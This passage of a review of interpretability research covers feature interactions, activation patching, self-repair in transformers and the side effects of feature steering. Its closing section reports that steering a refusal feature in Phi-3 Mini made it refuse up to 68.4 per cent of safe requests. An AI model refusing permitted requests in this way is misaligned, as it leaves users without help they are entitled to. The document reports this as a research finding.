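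Counting other layers and four smaller models, Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The median residual across prompts was positive in all of them. An estimate based on squared errors is almost never exactly zero, so this alone is weak evidence of interactions. But in a control where the score was just a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, the median residual never exceeded 0.0000000000002, so the interactions are real, though often small. At the main layers, the median residual ranged from 0.015 (IOI in Mistral) to 0.082 (pronouns in Llama), so single effects explained roughly 92 to 98 per cent of the variance.

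To test whether the result was due to the SAE, the researchers compared its features with random rotations of them. A rotation mixes the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total. Removing all 16 therefore has the same effect as before, and only the division into parts is different. Each cell in the table gives the median residual over 100 prompts, first for SAE features and then for rotated features.

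| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| IOI | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
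| Greater than | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

SAE features were more additive than arbitrary mixtures of features (rotations) in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of five or more and sometimes barely at all. For "greater than" in Mistral, they were more additive than the typical rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts. Even the arbitrary mixtures left at most 18 per cent of the variance unexplained. Much of the additivity therefore seems to come from how the later layers respond to changes of this size, whatever the parts are.

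Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on held-out subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. Pairs also helped when the fit was used to choose the subset with the highest score. The chosen subset fell short of the best available one by 2.7 per cent of the range of scores with single effects only, and by 0.5 per cent with pairs. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random triples gave worse predictions in every setting, so the improvement did not come only from having more coefficients. Pairs accounted for 87 per cent of the residual for agreement in Mistral, but only 28 per cent for "greater than" in Gemma.

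The rankings are more reliable than the residuals. When the researchers drew new subsets for the same prompts, the estimated residual typically varied by 14 per cent, while the rank correlation varied by less than half a per cent.

Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found no link between how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations and how well its features' single effects predict their joint effects. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the sum of single effects gave the wrong direction of change (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01). The residual correlated more strongly with these errors (0.27 to 0.43), but some correlation is expected because both numbers measure failures of the same fit.

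### Earlier and later layers

The main layers (22, 24 and 21) lie about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through their models, and this choice makes the residuals look smaller than they would at earlier layers. In Mistral, the residual for copying a name was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24, and for recalling a fact it was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. In Llama, the residual for "greater than" at layer 8 was 0.32, nearly as high as for a pure AND.

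Across three behaviours in the three main models, the residual was lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest in eight of nine cases. The rotated features showed the same drop in eight of nine, so part of the drop does not come from the SAE. A change made late in the network passes through fewer neurons, attention heads and normalisation steps before the output, so it has fewer chances to interact with other changes. The share of the residual that pairs could explain also rose from the earliest layer to the latest in all nine cases. Long stretches of computation seem to create interactions among larger groups, and short ones seem to create mostly pairwise interactions.

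Llama is a partial exception, which shows that having fewer layers left does not guarantee additivity. Its residual for "greater than" fell to 0.06 at layer 21 but rose to 0.21 at layer 27, and its residual for copying a name was higher at layer 27 (0.26) than at layer 8 (0.20).

### Combining steering directions

Adding features gives different results from removing them. Ma and colleagues took 16 steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B that had been selected in earlier work because they correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Each direction belongs to a different layer between 12 and 30 and has a fixed strength. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with 1,024 combinations of these directions, and used half of the combinations for fitting.

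| | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The effects of single directions therefore explain only about a third of the variation in accuracy. Adding the effects of pairs helps a lot but still leaves more than a third unexplained. Results for individual subjects, with 100 questions each, were erratic. The residual for single effects was 0.22 in engineering and 0.92 in chemistry, and in five subjects, including law and mathematics, adding pairs increased the held-out residual.

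Several differences between the two experiments could explain why removal looks almost additive when steering does not. Removal takes away parts of an activation the model produced itself, and the result may stay in a region where the later layers respond almost linearly. Removing only half of each contribution reduced the residual further in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if smaller changes are closer to linear. Steering adds something the prompt did not produce. It also acts at 16 layers, so a direction added at layer 12 changes the activations to which all the later directions are added, whereas the removals all took place at one layer.

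The residual also depends on the score, because a logit difference changes smoothly while an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the correct option trails the leading one by 1, and each of two directions closes the gap by 0.6. Their effects on the logits add up exactly, but neither direction alone changes the answer and the two together do. Measured by accuracy, this is an AND with a residual of 1/3. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps but probably not all. Because the residual is a share of the variance, it can be large even if the combinations hardly differ in accuracy, and a few borderline questions can then dominate it.

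No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The steering result is good evidence that the separate benefits of these directions can't be added together, but weaker evidence that the features interact strongly inside the network. Other studies of combined steering use different directions and scores.

### Interaction indices from game theory

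Game theorists faced a similar problem in dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their best-known solution, the Shapley value, credits each player with the change it makes on joining the team, averaged over random joining orders. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends this idea to groups of features. For a pair, the index is the four-run interaction averaged over random orders of the features, with the features that come before both members of the pair present in all four runs. An older index, the Shapley interaction index, averages the same quantity with different weights.

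The measured interaction between two features can depend on how an index weights the cases where other features are present or absent. For example, a score might be 1 when at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. The first two features then form an AND when the third is absent, with an interaction of +1, and an OR when it is present, with an interaction of −1. The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally, so it is zero for every pair. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the first case twice the weight of the second, so it is 1/3 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the second result more sensible, since majority voting is "all about interaction".

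Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* why theory alone does not settle the choice of index. Four natural conditions single out the Shapley value for individual players, but many different indices for pairs satisfy them. Their solution is to treat an index as the coefficients of a fitted formula, as Ma and colleagues do when they fit pairs. The pair terms in Ma and colleagues' decomposition weight all backgrounds equally, so they too are zero in the majority example. The additivity residual is 1/4 because the group of all three features still contributes, but this single number does not identify which features are responsible, whereas an index does.

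Any average over backgrounds can cancel in this way, so *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports redundancy (either feature is enough) and synergy (the two do more together) as separate quantities. Measuring both for GPT-2's attention heads on the IOI task revealed three heads that hardly matter when removed one at a time but have substantial synergy with others.

The other problem is that an exact index requires a run for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Sampling helps, but *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) estimated that even a sampled version would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each, on a small five-layer network. *SPEX* (2025) makes larger problems feasible by assuming that most interactions are negligible and searching for the few that are not. Its successor, *ProxySPEX*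 (2025), found that about 200 coefficients often describe a model's behaviour as well as a much larger number. Both use essentially the same decomposition as the additivity residual, but in their basic form they mask words in the prompt instead of removing features inside the model.

### Second derivatives

Another way to measure interaction takes less computation and doesn't require removing features. If the score f changes smoothly with the strengths zᵢ and zⱼ of two features, the second derivative ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is the rate at which one feature's effect changes as the other gets stronger. However, it describes the interaction only very close to one activation.

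Janizek and colleagues point out that second derivatives can miss every interaction in a network of ReLUs. Such a network consists of linear pieces joined at thresholds, and all second derivatives are zero on a linear piece. The unit that computed an AND by adding two strengths and outputting the excess over 1 has an interaction of +1, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Smooth networks have a similar problem. In one trained to compute an exclusive-or, the output levels off around all four combinations of inputs, so the second derivative is zero at those points. Their method, Integrated Hessians, replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation and averages the second derivative along a path from a baseline input to the real one. This recovers the interaction in the exclusive-or, but the result depends on the baseline.

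*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses second derivatives to correct attribution patching, a popular method for estimating the effect of replacing a component's activation in a language model. The method uses the gradient, which avoids a separate run for each component but treats the effect as linear. Zhang and Wang traced most of the method's error to the layers after the component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Correcting for the downstream curvature reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. That result came from a version that splits a large change into five steps, because a single correction can overshoot.

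This makes estimates for single components more accurate, but it does not account for how components combine. Accounting for combinations requires a cross term for every pair, and according to Zhang and Wang, the number of extra computations grows with the square of the number of components.

### Two-by-two patching

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a smooth score, the interaction given by the four-run formula equals the second derivative averaged over the region between the four activations, multiplied by the sizes and directions of the two changes. The four runs therefore measure interaction that a derivative at one point can miss.

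They also show that ordinary activation patching already contains an interaction, which people usually don't notice. Replacing an attention head's output in a normal run with its value from a corrupted prompt has one effect, and restoring its normal output in the corrupted run has another. The difference between these effects is exactly the interaction between that head and everything else the corruption changes.

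In GPT-2 small, this difference can be large. On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, restoring head 9 of layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, raised the logit difference by 2.58, while replacing it in the normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29. The head ranked first of 144 when restored and twelfth when replaced. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* also found it to be one of three heads that had almost no effect when removed alone. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when replaced in the normal run, but only one did when restored in the corrupted run, because the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name to detect.

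The effect of removing a group of heads can even change sign depending on which other heads remain. An earlier study had identified 26 of the 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, because those heads then favored the wrong name.

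Testing a head against everything else doesn't show which other heads it depends on, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs to test. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 36 chosen pairs of heads from successive steps of the circuit and found that removing either head made the other matter less, as with the two inputs to an AND.

When an output needs several features at once (an AND), removing them together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect exceeds the sum when any one of the features is enough (an OR). *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biological model rather than a language model, removed features in pairs and triples. The joint effect of three features from the same biological pathway was about 59 per cent of the sum of their separate effects, and 94 per cent of the measured effects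 fell short of the sum. The study interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once, but the results are at least as compatible with ANDs.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines what researchers can conclude from patching only one component at a time. Suppose component A, with output a, feeds component B, with output b, and b = ma + c. Patching A moves b along this line, and patching B leaves a at its normal value a₀. The product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is therefore zero in all these runs, so explanations with and without this interaction term fit the data equally well. Real components follow the line only roughly. Still, in 171 of 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the mean square of this term was more than ten times larger when both components were patched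 than when only one was.

Their remedy is to add the two missing runs for each state, one that changes A while holding B at its normal output and one that changes A while forcing B to a new output. They tried this on pairs of heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where "S-Inhibition" heads direct the attention of "Name Mover" heads away from the repeated name. In the median experiment, changing an S-Inhibition head altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.6 per cent of its typical size, although the largest deviation within an experiment was typically 17 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

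This is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit. Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output, which cuts the route through which S-Inhibition heads are supposed to influence it. They found that the two outputs combine almost additively in the rest of the network, but a two-by-two test measures only the interactions that its design leaves possible. The extra runs that such a test requires can't easily be replaced by extrapolation either. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single-patch results and used it to predict the interaction, the typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for predicting zero.

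### Choosing the baseline and the features

Interactions also depend on what replaces the removed part. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by both patching tests. The rank correlation between the tests was 0.996 when the corrupted prompt only changed whether one word was singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it contained no repeated name. The two tests could agree even less in larger models. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI, and GPT-2 XL had one of 0.10 on the "greater than" task. Similar prompts produce similar activations, and the interaction between two changes shrinks as they get smaller. A very mild corruption can therefore reveal hardly any interaction even when the network has a lot of it.

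Some test models contain little interaction. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers that a compiler builds from a written program, and the compiler stores each variable in its own set of dimensions. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction between any component and the rest, so a method that ignores interactions would pass a test on those 99.

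The residual also rose with the number of features. In Gemma-3 1B, Ma and colleagues found that it rose from 0.046 with the 6 strongest features to 0.087 with 20 for "greater than", and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying a name. For steering on MMLU-Pro, it was 0.26 with 6 directions and 0.79 with 20. The steering series used fewer sampled combinations than the main experiment, and its residual for the same 16 directions was 0.78, compared with 0.64 in the main experiment.

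## How later parts of the network respond when a component is removed

Removing a component from a language model changes the inputs to later components, and their outputs often change in ways that partly compensate for the removal. Researchers call this self-repair. It shows that the components are not independent modules, because a later component's effect depends on whether an earlier one is present. It also makes ablations harder to interpret. Researchers agree that the effect occurs but disagree about whether "repair" is the right word for it.

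### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first well-studied case came from GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model must choose the correct one of two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three "Name Mover" heads in the later layers that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. They scored the model by the logit difference between the two names, which averaged 3.56. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

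When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the score fell by only 5 per cent. They searched again for heads that directly influenced the output, found new ones copying the name, and called the eight most influential Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like Name Movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them.

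They also found two Negative Name Movers, which attend to the right name and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) connects these heads to the recovery. When the researchers replaced the signal from the Name Movers with its value on unrelated names, the gap between the negative heads' attention to the two names fell to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. These heads apparently suppress whichever name earlier heads have copied, so part of the recovery in GPT-2 comes from their lowering the right name's logit less when the copying stops.

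### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention or MLP layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts, using 15 different replacements.

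One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, leaving aside its influence on later layers. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is removed and later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

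McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after ablating a layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, which they called erasure, and that these layers lower it less after an ablation.

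When the removed attention layer was near the middle of the network, later attention layers contributed more and MLPs erased less, which together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. This "Hydra effect" was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the response. But almost all of the response to removing that layer came from MLPs erasing less, and little came from other attention layers.

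Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

### Single heads across ordinary text

It was possible that self-repair occurred only on narrow tasks or after drastic ablations. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text, using up to a million tokens per model. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured

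self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

with both changes measured for the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2 per cent of tokens where their direct effect was largest. Self-repair was incomplete on average, but it varied enormously between tokens, from almost none to enough to raise the correct token's logit above its value before the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted what removing them would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

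One of the two causes they identified is normalisation, which usually scales up what remains after a component is removed. They roughly estimated that this makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. In one Pythia model, they zeroed the output of a head followed only by the final normalisation. This could still raise the logit of the correct token, even where the head had been helping to predict that token.

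The other cause is later neurons that counteract the head. Suppose the head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons that responded varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

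Rushing and Nanda also offered a more speculative explanation, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer that each layer can improve. If one head doesn't do its job, the signal that the job is needed remains, and a later head can act on it. The Backup Name Movers support this explanation, since they copy names in some other texts and also start copying in IOI when given the activation that the Name Movers normally read. But heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have replacements.

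### Removal as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when an earlier one fails or changes in proportion to the earlier one's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal by degrees in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation.

Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one detail. The score was the average logit of the right answer's words ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's words. The dose, λ, describes how much of an early neuron's true-or-false signal remains. At +1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0, it is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, it has the value from the partner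 statement, which reverses the signal. In general,

neuron's value = m − λΔ/2

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner value minus the normal one.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of 0 holds the neuron at the midpoint, 4, and a dose of −1 reverses the signal by holding it at 2. Standard ablations also apply doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose their size. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond reversing the signal. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Replacing the neuron's value with its average gives a dose near 0 across a balanced dataset, but the dose can be large for a single pair of statements if the neuron's two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses with magnitudes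 as large as 5.1. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from unequal doses.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later neuron or direction. This is the amount by which the score falls when the later part takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the early neuron dosed in both runs. A positive E means that the later part supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that

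E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the later part contributes when the early signal is gone, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the contribution changes as follows.

| State of the early signal | Dose λ | Contribution E |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Removed | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 + 3 = +4 |

According to the formula, the later component responds to the early signal in the same way in both the intact and ablated runs. Someone who saw only those two runs might instead conclude that a counterproductive or inactive component had started to compensate for the removal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

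### Counterweights in four models

Ahmad and colleagues first looked for the core, their name for the neurons that carry most of the verdict. It consisted of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Reversing the core's signal removed 53 to 57 per cent of the whole model's effect on the verdict. They then tested 81 later neurons and directions, which they had chosen from the weights alone for raising or lowering the logits of words such as "true", "fake" or "lie".

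| Model | Core neurons | Core's share of the effect | Directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | Variance predicted at unseen doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 65% |

Of the 81 directions, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. One of the clearest counterweights is a neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". Its contribution, summed over a true statement and its false partner, was −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 when the core's signal was reversed. Effects were much smaller in Llama, where the featured counterweight went from −0.10 to about +0.04.

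Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicting the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of a direction's range. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is mostly gone, but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because a slightly curved one predicted the same results better. The standard for "following the law" was also lenient, since a direction qualified if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if the line fitted poorly.

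The weights partly predict how strong a counterweight or relay will be. The magnitude of γ tended to be larger when a direction's input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes to the residual stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but this alignment did not predict γ's sign. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three counterweights checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because replacing one value with another need not reduce the activation's norm as deletion does.

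In the three models with two core neurons, changing both neurons shifted the later directions more than changing either one alone. When the changes were small, the combined shift was larger than the sum of the separate shifts. A core neuron left unchanged still carries part of the signal.

Outside the range from +1 to −1, the response levels off and the formula stops working for most directions. Standard ablations can fall outside this range, as do some of the most dramatic reversals in the study. Qwen's strongest counterweight still opposed the verdict when the core's signal was fully reversed, and supported it only at doses that ordinary statements don't produce. The main results also come from one task, with the answer read at a single token. Because the researchers chose directions by their vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common each is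 in the network as a whole.

A smaller test on GPT-2's IOI circuit partly addresses these limits, since other researchers had chosen the task and the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used two Name Movers as the core and found that seven of the ten later heads followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were Backup Name Movers. The strongest was one of the negative heads from *Copy Suppression*, with a γ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. The other negative head had a curved response to the core. When the researchers also controlled the first negative head, this response became almost linear, which suggests that the second head had been responding to the core largely through the first.

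### Repair or unmasked opposition

According to the Hydra account, another part of the network takes over the removed component's function. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later part was already counteracting the component's signal and simply stops doing so when the signal is removed. They cite the backup heads in GPT-2 as an example.

In Ahmad and colleagues' formula, a negative γ shows only that a part contributes more as the early signal weakens, not that it opposes the answer in the intact model. If own = 3 and γ = −3, the contribution is 0 in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone. Such a part would behave like a backup, except that it would respond gradually. One attention direction in Mistral counts as a counterweight even though its fitted line shows it supporting the verdict in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not ruled out parts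 that become active only after an ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compare the two explanations most directly in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated heads that retrieve names in IOI prompts and measured how much of the recovery came from weaker suppression by copy-suppression heads, from the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and from normalisation. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the recovery was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for about 0.14.

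Known suppressors therefore account for about a third of the recovery in that model. However, the 0.51 is not a clean measure of backup, because it also includes any drop in suppression of the answer by neurons outside the small set of copy-suppression heads.

The balance also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models. They then repeated the ablation twice, first with the heads that had responded most fixed at their outputs from the intact model, and then with the copy-suppression heads fixed as well. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, in logits.

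| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss at the output | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and suppression heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The smallest model ended up performing slightly better than before the ablation, while most of the loss remained in the largest. In the smallest model, holding the suppression heads fixed mattered far more than holding the backup heads fixed, so its recovery came mostly from the suppression heads suppressing less. The backup heads mattered more in the largest model, though they prevented only part of the loss.

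Smaller models have more suppression that can be lifted when a component is removed. The suppression heads lowered the score by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and by 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because later suppression corrects an overshoot in the smaller models. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, whereas in the two largest it is greatest at the output. Suppression and overshoot broadly developed together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

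These studies suggest that much of self-repair, and in some cases nearly all of it, happens because later parts of the network suppress the answer less once the component is removed. Normalisation also contributes after deletions, and some heads respond in ways that help preserve the answer even when there was little suppression to begin with.

### What a single ablation misses

Ablating a component can understate its importance, whether later components compensate for its absence or counteract its output. Suppose an early component adds 5 to a score. In one network, a later component adds nothing while the early one is present and 4 when it is missing. In another, a later component subtracts four-fifths of whatever the early one adds. Removing the early component lowers the score by only 1 in both networks.

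| | Network with a backup | Network with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 1 |
| Early component removed | 4 | 0 |
| Later part removed | 5 | 5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing the early component lowers the score by only 1 in both networks, although the component itself adds 5 to the score. The four-run formula also gives the same interaction between the two parts, with 5 − 5 − 4 + 0 = −4 for the backup and 1 − 5 − 0 + 0 = −4 for the opponent. To tell the networks apart, one has to remove the later part alone, which changes nothing if that part is a backup and raises the score by 4 if it is an opponent.

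*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this kind of interaction to find heads that compensate for others, by measuring how much more a head matters once a main group of heads is gone. The paper checked this measure by ablating the main group while freezing one candidate head at a time, and recording how much of the recovery disappeared. The two measures were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of heads, including Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads. The method can find compensating heads, but it doesn't show whether they are backups or released opponents.

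The loss of 1 correctly predicts what happens when someone removes only the early component, but it understates what the component contributes and how much the behaviour depends on it when the later part is missing or doesn't respond. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for finding circuits, because recovery is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit passed simple tests of completeness, but when they searched for heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model would make the two differ most, the scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score.

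The same problem arises when engineers compress a model. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54. A small loss at the output is therefore weak evidence that a damaged part still works. A test on a small model may also be a poor guide to a large one, because the share of such damage that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters to 91 per cent in the one with 12 billion.

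Nearly all of this evidence concerns layers, heads and neurons. These studies don't establish whether features also show a Hydra effect, a question McGrath and colleagues raised in 2023. But removing an SAE feature also changes the input to every later layer, so experimenters have the same reason to check how those layers respond.

### Removing heads to improve a task

Removing a component sometimes makes a model better at a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for such cases in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They set each attention head's output to zero in turn, kept the ten most promising heads, and tried every combination of up to three. They then tested the best combination on separate questions, without further training.

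Accuracy rose in all 12 model-task pairs. The largest gain was in arithmetic for SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0 to 74.3 per cent in arithmetic and from 47.8 to 53.0 per cent in programming. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points, and some could be due to chance. The 13-point gain is much less likely to be due to chance, since the researchers measured it on 1,000 questions they had not used to choose the heads.

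The removed heads might resemble the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score on IOI, but Nguyen and colleagues did not identify what the heads were doing in the real models. They did prove that ordinary training can produce such heads in a simplified attention model that learns two conflicting tasks. Suppose one task requires the model to multiply an input by 2 and the other requires it to ignore that input. The best compromise is to multiply by 1, which leaves an average squared error of 1 on each task. In the simplified model, training concentrates this compromise in a particular head. Removing that head reduces the error to 0 on the task that should ignore the input and raises it to 4 on the other.

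## Side effects of turning one feature up or down

An SAE feature is a much finer target than an attention head, so changing one might leave other behaviour alone. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this five months after Golden Gate Claude. The study steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features from the model's dictionary that related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. It measured the effects on the model's knowledge, its social biases and its answers to questions about abortion and immigration.

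For all 29 features, strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The researchers called this range the "sweet spot". Outside it, accuracy fell sharply, and extreme values could make the model unusable.

Off-target effects appeared even inside the sweet spot. One feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score on BBQ, a test of nine kinds of social bias, by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

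Broad effects can be desirable. Turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered all nine bias scores, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives also tended to lower all nine, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers tested only 29 features out of millions. They also sampled only ten answers per question, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

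### A refusal feature and a philosophy feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found larger losses when they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They looked at which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, then turned up the candidates one at a time and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. In the main tests they held it at a strength of 10 or 12. The refusal figures in the table come from the Wild Guard prompt set, and the last three rows give accuracy on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic.

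| | Unsteered | Held at 10 | Held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
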